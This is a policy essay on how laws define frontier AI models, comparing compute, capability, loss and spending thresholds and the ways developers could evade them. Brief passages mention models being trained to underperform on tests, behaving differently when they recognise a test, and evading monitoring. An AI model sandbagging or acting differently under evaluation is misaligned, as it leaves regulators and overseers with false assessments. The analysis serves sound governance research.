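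The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can run such large jobs, and that they report the jobs to one another or to a central body. This reporting would require new rules or voluntary agreement. The aim is to make evasion slow. Training usually takes about 100 days, and if hiding it took three years, the model would be out of date by the time it was finished. The method offers less protection when a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, because the company that keeps the records then has a reason to hide the run.

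### Merging models, or selling them together

Cumulative counting is harder to apply when a developer trains models separately and then merges them, for instance by averaging their parameters. The European Commission tells providers to count the compute used to produce all the merged parameters, so merging two unrelated models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each would give a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

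Merged models often share a starting point, however. Suppose a company trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 operations and makes two copies. It trains one copy for programming and the other for science, using 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, and then merges them. Each copy has used a total of 6.5 × 10^25 operations. Adding the two totals gives 1.3 × 10^26, but that counts the base model twice. Counting each operation once gives 9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. Counting once makes more sense because the chips did the work only once, but the Commission's guidelines do not settle whether shared training should be counted once or twice.

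SB 53 does not mention merging. It counts modifications to "a preceding foundation model", and a merged model has at least two preceding models. A court could treat merging as a material modification of one of them, but would then have to decide whether the other model's training counts.

A company can also sell several models as one product, using software to send each question to the most suitable one. Two models each trained with 6 × 10^25 operations could answer through the same chatbot without either being a frontier model, because these laws count compute per model, not per product. Developers have good engineering reasons to do this, so a regulator would struggle to prove that a company meant to avoid the law. But the product may be weaker than a single model trained with the combined compute, which limits the advantage.

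### Distillation and other uncounted work

Much of a distilled model's ability comes from compute that the EU excludes and SB 53 does not address. New York has dropped its separate rule for distilled models.

Under California's SB 53, the effect of distillation depends on who trained the larger model. Suppose a company with over $500 million in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keeps it for internal use and releases a version distilled with 2 × 10^25 operations. The company is still a large frontier developer, because the law covers training as well as release. Its safety framework must address internal use of the large model, but it can release the small one without a transparency report. If a different company trains a small model on the large model's answers and trains nothing else, it has no duties under the law.

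In the EU, a distilled model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would not trigger the presumption, and its developer might argue that the larger model was never on the market. That argument is weak if the larger model produced the training data for a commercial one. Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others.

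Other exclusions can also help developers stay below a threshold. The hypothetical provider described earlier expected to reach 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, including 1.2 × 10^24 spent on private training text. If it published the text, the EU would no longer count that part, and the total would fall to 9.5 × 10^24, below the threshold. However, competitors could then train on the same text.

Counting all compute towards the threshold would give developers close to it a reason to run fewer safety tests. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose seven principles for accounting standards that reduce gaming without discouraging developers from managing risk. The Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming, so running them does not bring a developer closer to the threshold. It also excludes exploratory experiments, but that exclusion is easier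 to abuse because the developer decides what to call an experiment.

### Using another company

SB 53's affiliate rule stops a rich company from escaping the revenue test by using a subsidiary with no sales. The rule depends on control, so if a cloud company finances an AI laboratory but does not control it, the cloud company's revenue does not count.

The rule also covers only revenue, and SB 53 does not add up the compute of related companies. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and hands it to a sister company, which adds another 6 × 10^25. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but on a literal reading neither subsidiary is a frontier developer. A court might well reject that reading, because the legislature directed that the law "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". It would be harder to apply SB 53 to the same hand-over between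 two independent companies. In the EU, the second company would normally become the model's provider, because it used more than a third of the original compute.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act deals with corporate structure more thoroughly:

| | Digital Markets Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies count as one | All those linked by control, throughout the law | Those linked by control, for revenue only |
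| Splitting to avoid the thresholds | Article 13 forbids it, whether by contractual, commercial, technical or other means | No specific ban |
| If a company splits anyway | The Commission can still designate it | A court would have to interpret the definitions broadly |
| Power to investigate | The Commission can demand information as soon as it suspects splitting | None specific to the thresholds |

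A clause like Article 13 would help with the two subsidiaries, but less with merged or distilled models. It forbids dividing a service "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, and a developer can usually give a technical reason for training several models. It also doesn't forbid staying small. The AI Act has no such clause for its compute threshold, but the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, which partly makes up for the gap.

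### Stopping just below the number

A developer can also simply stop training early, for instance at 9.9 × 10^25 operations. This is legal, and California cannot designate the model.

The formula that Ho and colleagues used to relate compute to capability gives a rough idea of what stopping early costs. For a developer that had planned a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the loss is:

0.168 × ln(1.2 × 10^26 / 9.9 × 10^25) ≈ 0.03 points

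The best models improve by about 0.55 points a year, so the developer gives up about three weeks of progress. If it had planned to use 5 × 10^26, it would lose 0.27 points, or about six months of progress. Staying below the threshold is therefore a real temptation only for developers whose plans exceed it slightly.

The revenue test gives developers a similar incentive at the end of the year. If accounting rules allowed, a frontier developer heading for $505 million in annual revenue could delay $6 million of December sales until January and put off the stricter duties for a year.

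### Hiding or misreporting compute

SB 53 does not require developers to report their training compute, so a company could hide a frontier model by not publishing the required documents, without falsifying a number. If the Attorney General finds out, a large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The EU requires providers to send a notification that includes a compute figure. The maximum fine for not sending one rises with the company's worldwide turnover, and is €600 million for a provider with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also fine a provider that gives incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information.

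Employees are the most likely to know that a reported compute figure is false. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who report a violation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. But the term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who runs the training cluster or an accountant who pays the cloud bills may know the true total and not qualify. They would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report illegal conduct. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers workers in any role, including contractors.

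### What outsiders can check

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published design and data | Training compute, by calculation | Many leading developers publish neither |
| Chip purchases | The most a company could have used | How many chips worked on one model |
| Cloud records | Who used which chips, and for how long | What the job was, and anything done in the developer's own data centres |
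| Energy use | Whether a site was busy | Which model it was training, if any |

Published estimates of training compute are scarcest for closed AI systems, the ones that matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) looked at 62 AI systems and found estimates for all 35 whose parameters anyone can download, but for only eight of the 27 closed systems.

It is hard for outsiders to establish even how many chips a company has, let alone what the chips are doing. In August 2026 The Guardian reported from internal documents that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed, a figure the company rejected, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Experts had forecast twice as many (ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится*, 2026), a large error if the documents are right.

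Energy use has the same limitation. The 20,000-chip cluster described earlier would draw roughly 28 megawatts, including cooling. An electricity meter could show that the site ran at full power for 145 days, but not whether the chips were training one model above 10^26 operations, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions.

Estimates for individual models have been wrong by similar amounts. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of the Alibaba model's compute was almost twice the true figure. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish says people often overestimate its models too, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An outside estimate above a threshold is therefore a good reason to ask a developer for its records, but it is weak evidence that the developer has broken the law.

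Chip records can also overstate the compute that legally counts toward a threshold. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The EU does not count repeated calculations, so the declaration could be honest if they account for the difference. With the same overhead, a run that legally counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP would appear in the chip records as 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

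Researchers are working on more direct checks. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches the work its operator has declared. The method works well when the inspector has a good reference recording, but it can fail without warning if the recording is corrupt. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a secure processor to each chip. The processor would attach a receipt to every intermediate result, so that an inspector could trace a finished model back to its random starting point and add up the operations. That would solve the problem of merged models with a shared base, provided the system tracked which operations it had already counted. But a regulator could not use it on models trained on ordinary chips.

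### What an audit could achieve

An auditor with access to the company's own records could do much better than an outsider. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), of the AI Futures Project, describe a scheme in which a company would log every computing job with the chips it used, how long it ran, who started it and, for research, the code and data. The company would then classify the jobs and publish, perhaps every two weeks, the shares of its compute that went to improving AI capabilities, serving customers and other purposes. An independent auditor would verify the result.

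Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that the auditor would check that the computing it can see matches what the company has declared, and that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. Dean and Larsen worry particularly about companies using outside data centres and labelling capability research as something else. They consider their basic scheme too easy to cheat, but estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had a strong reason to deceive the auditor. In a blog post introducing the proposal, they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

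The 6% error applies to how a company divides up all its computing, because the scheme is meant to slow AI development. An error that size is less reassuring if the aim is to enforce a compute threshold. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation. In a year they perform about 1.26 × 10^27 operations, and 6% of that is 7.6 × 10^25. If the whole error were secret training, the company could hide a model trained with over seven times the EU threshold, though not quite one above California's. A company with more chips could hide a model trained with more compute.

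An audit of one model's records would be more useful for this purpose. If it were accurate to within 6%, only models reported at between about 9.4 × 10^25 and 1.06 × 10^26 would remain in doubt in California. The EU currently accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. But the audit would start from a model the company had declared, so the regulator would still need to check the company's total computing to find undeclared models.

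Dean and Larsen recommend that companies first put their disclosures in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, so that misreporting could bring a penalty, and later in financial filings, where false statements have more serious consequences. Anthropic has already voluntarily published a breakdown of its computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but the breakdown does not include a compute total for each model. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. They would monitor figures like these and have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

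### How firms behave near other thresholds

Economists have measured how firms respond to thresholds in other areas of law. In France, a firm with 50 employees has to set up a works council and share profits with its staff, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen compared the sizes of French firms from 1995 to 2007 with the smooth distribution their economic model predicted without the rules. More than twice as many firms had 49 employees as had 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

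The GDP figures depend heavily on the model, and some of the firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gap at 50 was much smaller in payroll records than in tax filings, which suggests that many firms under-reported their staff instead of hiring fewer people. A cluster of reported figures just below a threshold can therefore reflect false reporting as well as caution.

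Some American banks stayed just below the Dodd-Frank Act's thresholds of $10 billion and $50 billion in assets to avoid the rules that apply above them. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) uses the number of banks just below each threshold to estimate how much banks would pay to avoid those rules. The estimated cost of the rules was substantial, but well below what banks had claimed. Each threshold triggers several rules at once, including a cap on debit card fees at $10 billion, so the method cannot easily show which rules banks were avoiding.

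For years, New York Community Bancorp sold loans to keep its average assets under the $50 billion threshold, and it said so openly. It had about $49 billion in assets at the end of 2017 and about $52 billion at the end of 2018, after Congress had raised the threshold.

The largest global banks have used timing to reduce their extra capital requirement, which depends on a score that regulators calculated mainly from year-end figures. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2019), in *Behind the scenes of the beauty contest*, found that these banks reduced a range of activities at the end of the year, especially the banks with the most to gain. A bank that cut its score from 235 points to 229 would move down a bucket and need half a percentage point less capital, or €2.5 billion on €500 billion of risk-adjusted assets. Banks also have other reasons to shrink in December, such as taxes based on year-end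 balance sheets, so the capital requirement may not explain the whole effect. In 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end figures. Developers can't lower a cumulative compute count through this kind of timing, because operations stay in the total once the chips have performed them.

### Whether AI developers have done the same

By early December 2026, no AI developer was publicly known to have split a run, moved training to another company or stopped early to avoid a legal threshold. That is weak evidence that none has. Economists could see the French firms clustering at 49 employees because they had exact records for every firm. But most closed AI models have no public compute estimate, and many existing estimates could be wrong by a factor of three. If ten developers had all stopped at 9 × 10^25 operations, estimates for their models could range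 from 3 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^26, and the cluster would go unnoticed.

Anthropic does not appear to have kept the compute totals of its 2026 models low to avoid the threshold. Many were well below 10^26, according to the statement backslashN quotes. A company trying to avoid the threshold would have reason to get as close to it as possible. Anthropic has also proposed a federal threshold one-tenth as high.

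The clearest example in the AI industry is Nvidia's response to US export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded set limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was legally offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with connections slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it below the limit. A year later the government removed the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 under the controls, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit the new limits.

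## Capability tests, combined tests and the choice between fixed rules and discretion

The export limits measured technical properties of chips, so Nvidia could stay within them by slowing its chips' connections. Developers can avoid compute thresholds in a similar way, because these also measure a technical property. A capability test measures what a model can do, so a developer that wants to stay outside the law has to either build a weaker model or make a strong one perform badly in the test.

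The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on the capabilities relevant to the risks and adjust it as models improve. The federal centre would have to decide how to measure those capabilities.

### Three ways to measure capability

The most direct method is to test a model for a particular dangerous ability. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat simulations in which novices try to carry out the core steps of a biological attack. Only some of them have access to the model, and the difference in success rates between the two groups shows how much it helps.

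Suppose nine of 30 people succeed with the model, while three of another 30 succeed without it. The model appears to raise the success rate by 20 percentage points, but the 95% margin of error for groups this small is also about 20 points. If a law covered models that raised the rate by at least 15 points, the trial would not be enough to determine whether the law covered this model. Halving the margin would take about four times as many people, and the result would still apply to only one kind of attack.

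An index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

The formula shows why easy benchmarks stop being useful. If a is 1.5, a model three points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.9%, and one four points above it scores 99.8%. The second model is almost two years ahead at the recent rate of progress, but scores less than one percentage point higher. An index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the supply is running short. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant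 model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Even an index with ample data gives a range, not an exact figure. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. A law with a cut-off of 155 would have to specify whether the central estimate determines coverage and, if not, who gets the benefit of the doubt.

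The third candidate is pretraining loss. The model assigns a probability p to each token in a text it has not seen, given the tokens before it, and the loss is the average of −ln(p). A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and at 60% the loss would be 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a measure that developers could compare. They would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not exceed one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. Pachocki wanted to slow development, but a legislature could also use loss to decide which models a law covers.

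Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in training methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A compute threshold would have captured this change only to the extent that OpenAI used more compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers loss a much better guide than compute alone. Developers can also track loss during training and forecast its final value, whereas most benchmark results come later.

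Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000, the company that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 1.0 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,400 reports 0.71. A regulator could fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

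### Kaplan's case against relying on loss

In his December reply to Pachocki, Kaplan welcomed the exchange of data but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures he used, which combine OpenAI's loss data with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

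| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A law that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 and left out o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. A low loss is therefore a reasonable ground for covering a model, but a high loss is no reason to exempt one.

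A developer can also make the loss worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, which makes its loss infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. To look for them, the auditor would have to read the training code and data. Even then, some cases would be unclear, such as a company switching to a training method that no longer aims to predict the next token.

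Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). His concern matters less for a scope test than for a cap, because a covered developer could still train as it liked if it met the safety duties. Only developers close to the cut-off would have a reason to change their methods.

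Besides loss, Kaplan would track a capability score taken after all training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The capability score could decide which models a law covers. The research speed-up is a property of a laboratory more than of a single model, so it would fit better in a test applied to the firm.

Measuring that speed-up depends heavily on the firm's cooperation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on extensive internal access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. A regulator with the same evidence might reach a sound decision but be unable to publish its reasons in full, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council lost its case against MetLife because its reasoning was weak.

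### Testing a model before the law applies to it

A law that covers only models with a certain test score gives developers a reason not to test, since the result could bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this especially harmful because the public relies on those developers for most of what it knows about the risks.

Legislators can avoid this by basing the duty to test on something else, such as compute or spending, or by having the government run the tests. The EU's presumption gives developers a reason to test voluntarily, because low scores can help them rebut it.

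Testers have to get the model's best performance. A developer could submit the model without the software tools that customers will use, or train it to do badly on known questions. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes including some private benchmarks in an index to make it harder to game. A developer can't train a model to fail specific questions that the developer has never seen, but could still suppress the model's knowledge of a whole subject and restore it after the test. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test, and Pachocki expects this to happen more as loss falls.

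Test results also arrive late for duties that begin during training, such as protecting the model's files. Forecasts can help. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods of predicting benchmark scores, some directly from compute or release date and others by first estimating the model's overall ability. A forecast that a planned model will probably reach the cut-off could be enough to require better security. However, these methods extrapolate from earlier models, so they are least reliable for models trained in unusual ways, which compute thresholds are also most likely to miss.

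### Research spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by applying the test to the firm. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is illustrative. Anthropic later proposed the same amount in its federal framework, as an alternative to a revenue test and alongside a compute threshold.

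Their main argument is that companies change more slowly than models do. A definition of training compute has to settle whether to count failed runs and how to treat models that keep learning after release. It may even have to address a small model whose design came from a larger, covered one. States could answer these questions differently, so a model might be covered in one state but not in another. Legislators who are not technical experts can also understand a company's spending more easily than these details of training.

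They also think many of the risks come from the firm rather than from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method, or let a disloyal employee sabotage its safety systems. Two models that are fairly safe alone could be dangerous together if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other can provide information about biological weapons. A law that regulates the firm can require it to report new dangerous abilities at regular intervals, without having to define when an updated model becomes a new one.

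The first objection they consider is that a company could spread its spending over several subsidiaries. They reply that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier (five to ten in the United States, by their count). The reply is convincing for subsidiaries but less so for independent partners, which could divide the research without common ownership.

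Ball and Ramakrishnan are more troubled by the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier. A spending test would miss a firm that copied last year's best model for $20 million. They answer that the leading firms would still create distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit to having no very good solution for everyone else. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

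It is also hard to decide which spending counts. Their definition covers work aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could say that it was only building a better shopping assistant. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, faced a similar problem in classifying how laboratories use their computing. They would rather count too much than too little, and note that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. That would work for a specialist such as Anthropic, but a company like Amazon would need to separate its AI research from its other business, and its accountants would have some freedom in deciding what to include.

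### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider laws that combine spending with compute. Suppose each test alone misses 20% of dangerous developers and wrongly covers 10% of harmless ones, and suppose the two tests make their mistakes independently:

| | One test | Both required ("and") | Either is enough ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous developers missed | 20% | 36% | 4% |
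| Harmless developers covered | 10% | 1% | 19% |

In practice, compute and spending tests are not independent, because both depend on how much money a company has. A cheap but dangerous model is likely to fall below both thresholds. Covering developers that meet either threshold will therefore catch fewer of those the compute test misses than the table suggests. A capability test complements a compute test better because it does not depend on money.

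South Korea's combined test goes further than California's. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators of the most powerful AI systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents. Under the enforcement decree and the science ministry's criteria, a system is covered only if it meets all three conditions: it was trained using at least 10^26 FLOP, it uses the most advanced AI technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

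When the Act took effect, the ministry held that no existing system qualified. Epoch AI had by then estimated xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the compute condition. If that estimate is right, the other two conditions, which both require judgement, must have excluded it. Korean developers can therefore be certain that these duties do not apply to them only if they are below 10^26 FLOP, because above it the answer depends on how officials interpret the other two conditions.

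A law can also apply its tests in sequence, using a simple test to decide which developers must undergo a more demanding one. Heim and Koessler recommended compute for the first test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators could once roughly predict a new model's capabilities from the inputs used to develop it. Those predictions become less reliable as more progress comes from other sources, which is a reason to set a low threshold for the first test and let the second determine which developers the law covers.

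### Four developers under three designs

Under a law of this kind, a developer might enter the first stage if it trained a model using more than 10^25 operations or had spent over $1 billion on AI research in the previous calendar year. It would have to protect the model's files during training and submit the finished model to a government laboratory, which would have 45 days to test it. If the model reached a published index score or showed a listed dangerous ability, the developer would have the full safety duties. Otherwise, the developer would have no further duties until it significantly updated the model.

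The table compares this design with the laws of the EU and California. Each developer operates in both places and has trained no larger model. Only the laboratory spends over $1 billion on AI research.

| Developer | EU | California | Filter, then assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with $30 million in revenue and a mediocre model at 2 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk, with a reasonable case for rebuttal | Not covered | Tested, then released |
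| Laboratory with $3 billion in revenue and one of the best models, at 7 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk, with almost no case for rebuttal | Not covered | Fully covered |
| Start-up with $20 million in revenue and a distilled model near the frontier, at 4 × 10^24 | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Not covered | Missed |
| Retailer with $40 billion in revenue and a mediocre model at 1.5 × 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk, and further above the threshold, which weakens its case | Large frontier developer | Tested, then released |

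California covers only the retailer, whose model is mediocre, and leaves out the laboratory with one of the best models in the world. The EU covers the laboratory but also two developers of weak models, at least until they rebut the presumption. The two-stage design classifies all three correctly, but it requires testing two models that turn out not to warrant coverage. It also needs a testing laboratory that can finish within 45 days and tests that developers cannot easily game.

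The distilled model meets none of the three automatic tests. Only the EU could still cover it, by designating it under the criteria in Annex XIII, but the Commission would first have to notice the model. These developers are all awkward cases, and a rich laboratory with a leading model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would be covered under every design.

### Kaplow on rules and standards

Choosing between California's approach and the EU's designation power is a case of choosing between rules and standards, an old question in legal theory. Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, gave the standard economic treatment in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, that decision comes before people act, while under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an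 excessive speed, it comes afterwards.

Rules take more work to write than standards, because officials have to gather the information and decide in advance. Applying a standard takes more work, because everyone who wants to comply has to predict what a court will decide, and the court then has to decide it. The choice therefore depends mostly on how often similar cases arise. If thousands of businesses dispose of the same chemical, it takes less work to study the chemical once and publish a rule. If one factory uses a rare substance, writing a rule for it in advance would waste effort, since the question may never come up.

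Kaplow also separated this choice from the choice between simple and complicated laws. A rule can take many factors into account, although people often criticise rules for being crude. The 10^26 threshold is a simple rule, and the Basel Committee's score for global banks is a complicated one. A rule that people understand may also produce better behaviour than a more accurate standard that they can't afford to get advice about.

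In these terms, a fixed compute threshold is a rule, and designation is closer to a standard. A presumption begins as a rule and becomes more like a standard if the company contests it, as ByteDance did. Designation differs from Kaplow's examples in who bears the risk of uncertainty. A speeding driver is penalised for guessing wrong, but the Commission does not expect a developer below the threshold to follow the safety rules until it has designated the model. The public bears more of the risk, because the model may be in use without safeguards while officials decide.

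The small number of frontier developers is a reason to favour discretion. A regulator could study ten firms individually, and writing an elaborate rule for so few would not save much work. Assessing models takes more work, since one firm may release several a year and Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 77 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026.

Fast change also favors a standard, because lawmakers would have to keep rewriting a rule. But it removes one of the usual benefits of a standard, which is that people can learn what it means from court precedents. A decision in 2026 that a certain model was not among the most advanced would offer little guidance by 2028.

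The best argument for a rule is that experts are scarce, and a rule needs them only when it is written, while a standard needs them for every case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks and points to the securities industry's self-regulatory body as a model. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering such a body for AI. This body could draw on the industry's experts, but its rules would bind "all frontier AI developers", so someone would still have to define which developers those are.

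When the stakes are high, accuracy matters more than administrative cost, but this doesn't settle whether fixed rules or discretion would be more accurate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think that ideally, independent assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a maximum. They acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, which makes this system more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than a simpler limit would be.

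US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute and may require clear authority from Congress for decisions of major importance, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses. An agency with a vague mandate to decide which models are dangerous could therefore lose in court even if its technical judgement was good.

### A worked comparison of costs

Suppose a legislature expects 40 new models before it next revises the law, and four of them are dangerous. Each dangerous model the law misses raises the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point, an expected cost of $50 million. Covering a harmless model costs its developer $1 million. A fixed threshold misses one of the dangerous models. A regulator that assesses every model has a 10% chance of missing each dangerous one, so it misses 0.4 on average.

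| | Fixed threshold | Assessing every model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | $3 million | $1 million |
| Applying it to 40 models | $2 million ($50,000 each) | $32 million ($800,000 each) |
| Harmless models covered | $12 million (12 models) | $3 million (3 models) |
| Dangerous models missed | $50 million (1 model) | $20 million (0.4 models) |
| Total | $67 million | $56 million |

These figures are invented to illustrate what the choice depends on. Assessment is cheaper here because it misses fewer dangerous models. If the regulator were short of staff or under political pressure and missed more than about 15% of them, the fixed threshold would be cheaper. A decision that comes months after a model's release has much the same effect as a miss. The fixed threshold would also be cheaper if each miss cost less than about $32 million, because the extra accuracy would then not justify the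 cost of the assessments.

Changing the number of models alone does not reverse the result, because the threshold also makes more mistakes when there are more models. Kaplow's point about frequency applies if lawmakers can pay for a better rule. It would be worth spending up to $28 million more on a rule as accurate as individual assessment if there were 40 models, but only up to $1 million more if there were four. For frontier AI, however, nobody yet knows which measurable facts such a rule should use, no matter how much a legislature is willing to spend.

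A first-stage filter could cost less than either option. If writing both stages cost $4 million and the filter removed 20 harmless models, the regulator would assess only 20, and the total would fall to about $43 million. But if one of the dangerous models also fell below the filter, the total would rise to about $88 million, more than the cost of the fixed threshold. A regulator that could designate models below the filter, as the European Commission can, would avoid most of that loss if it found the model in time.
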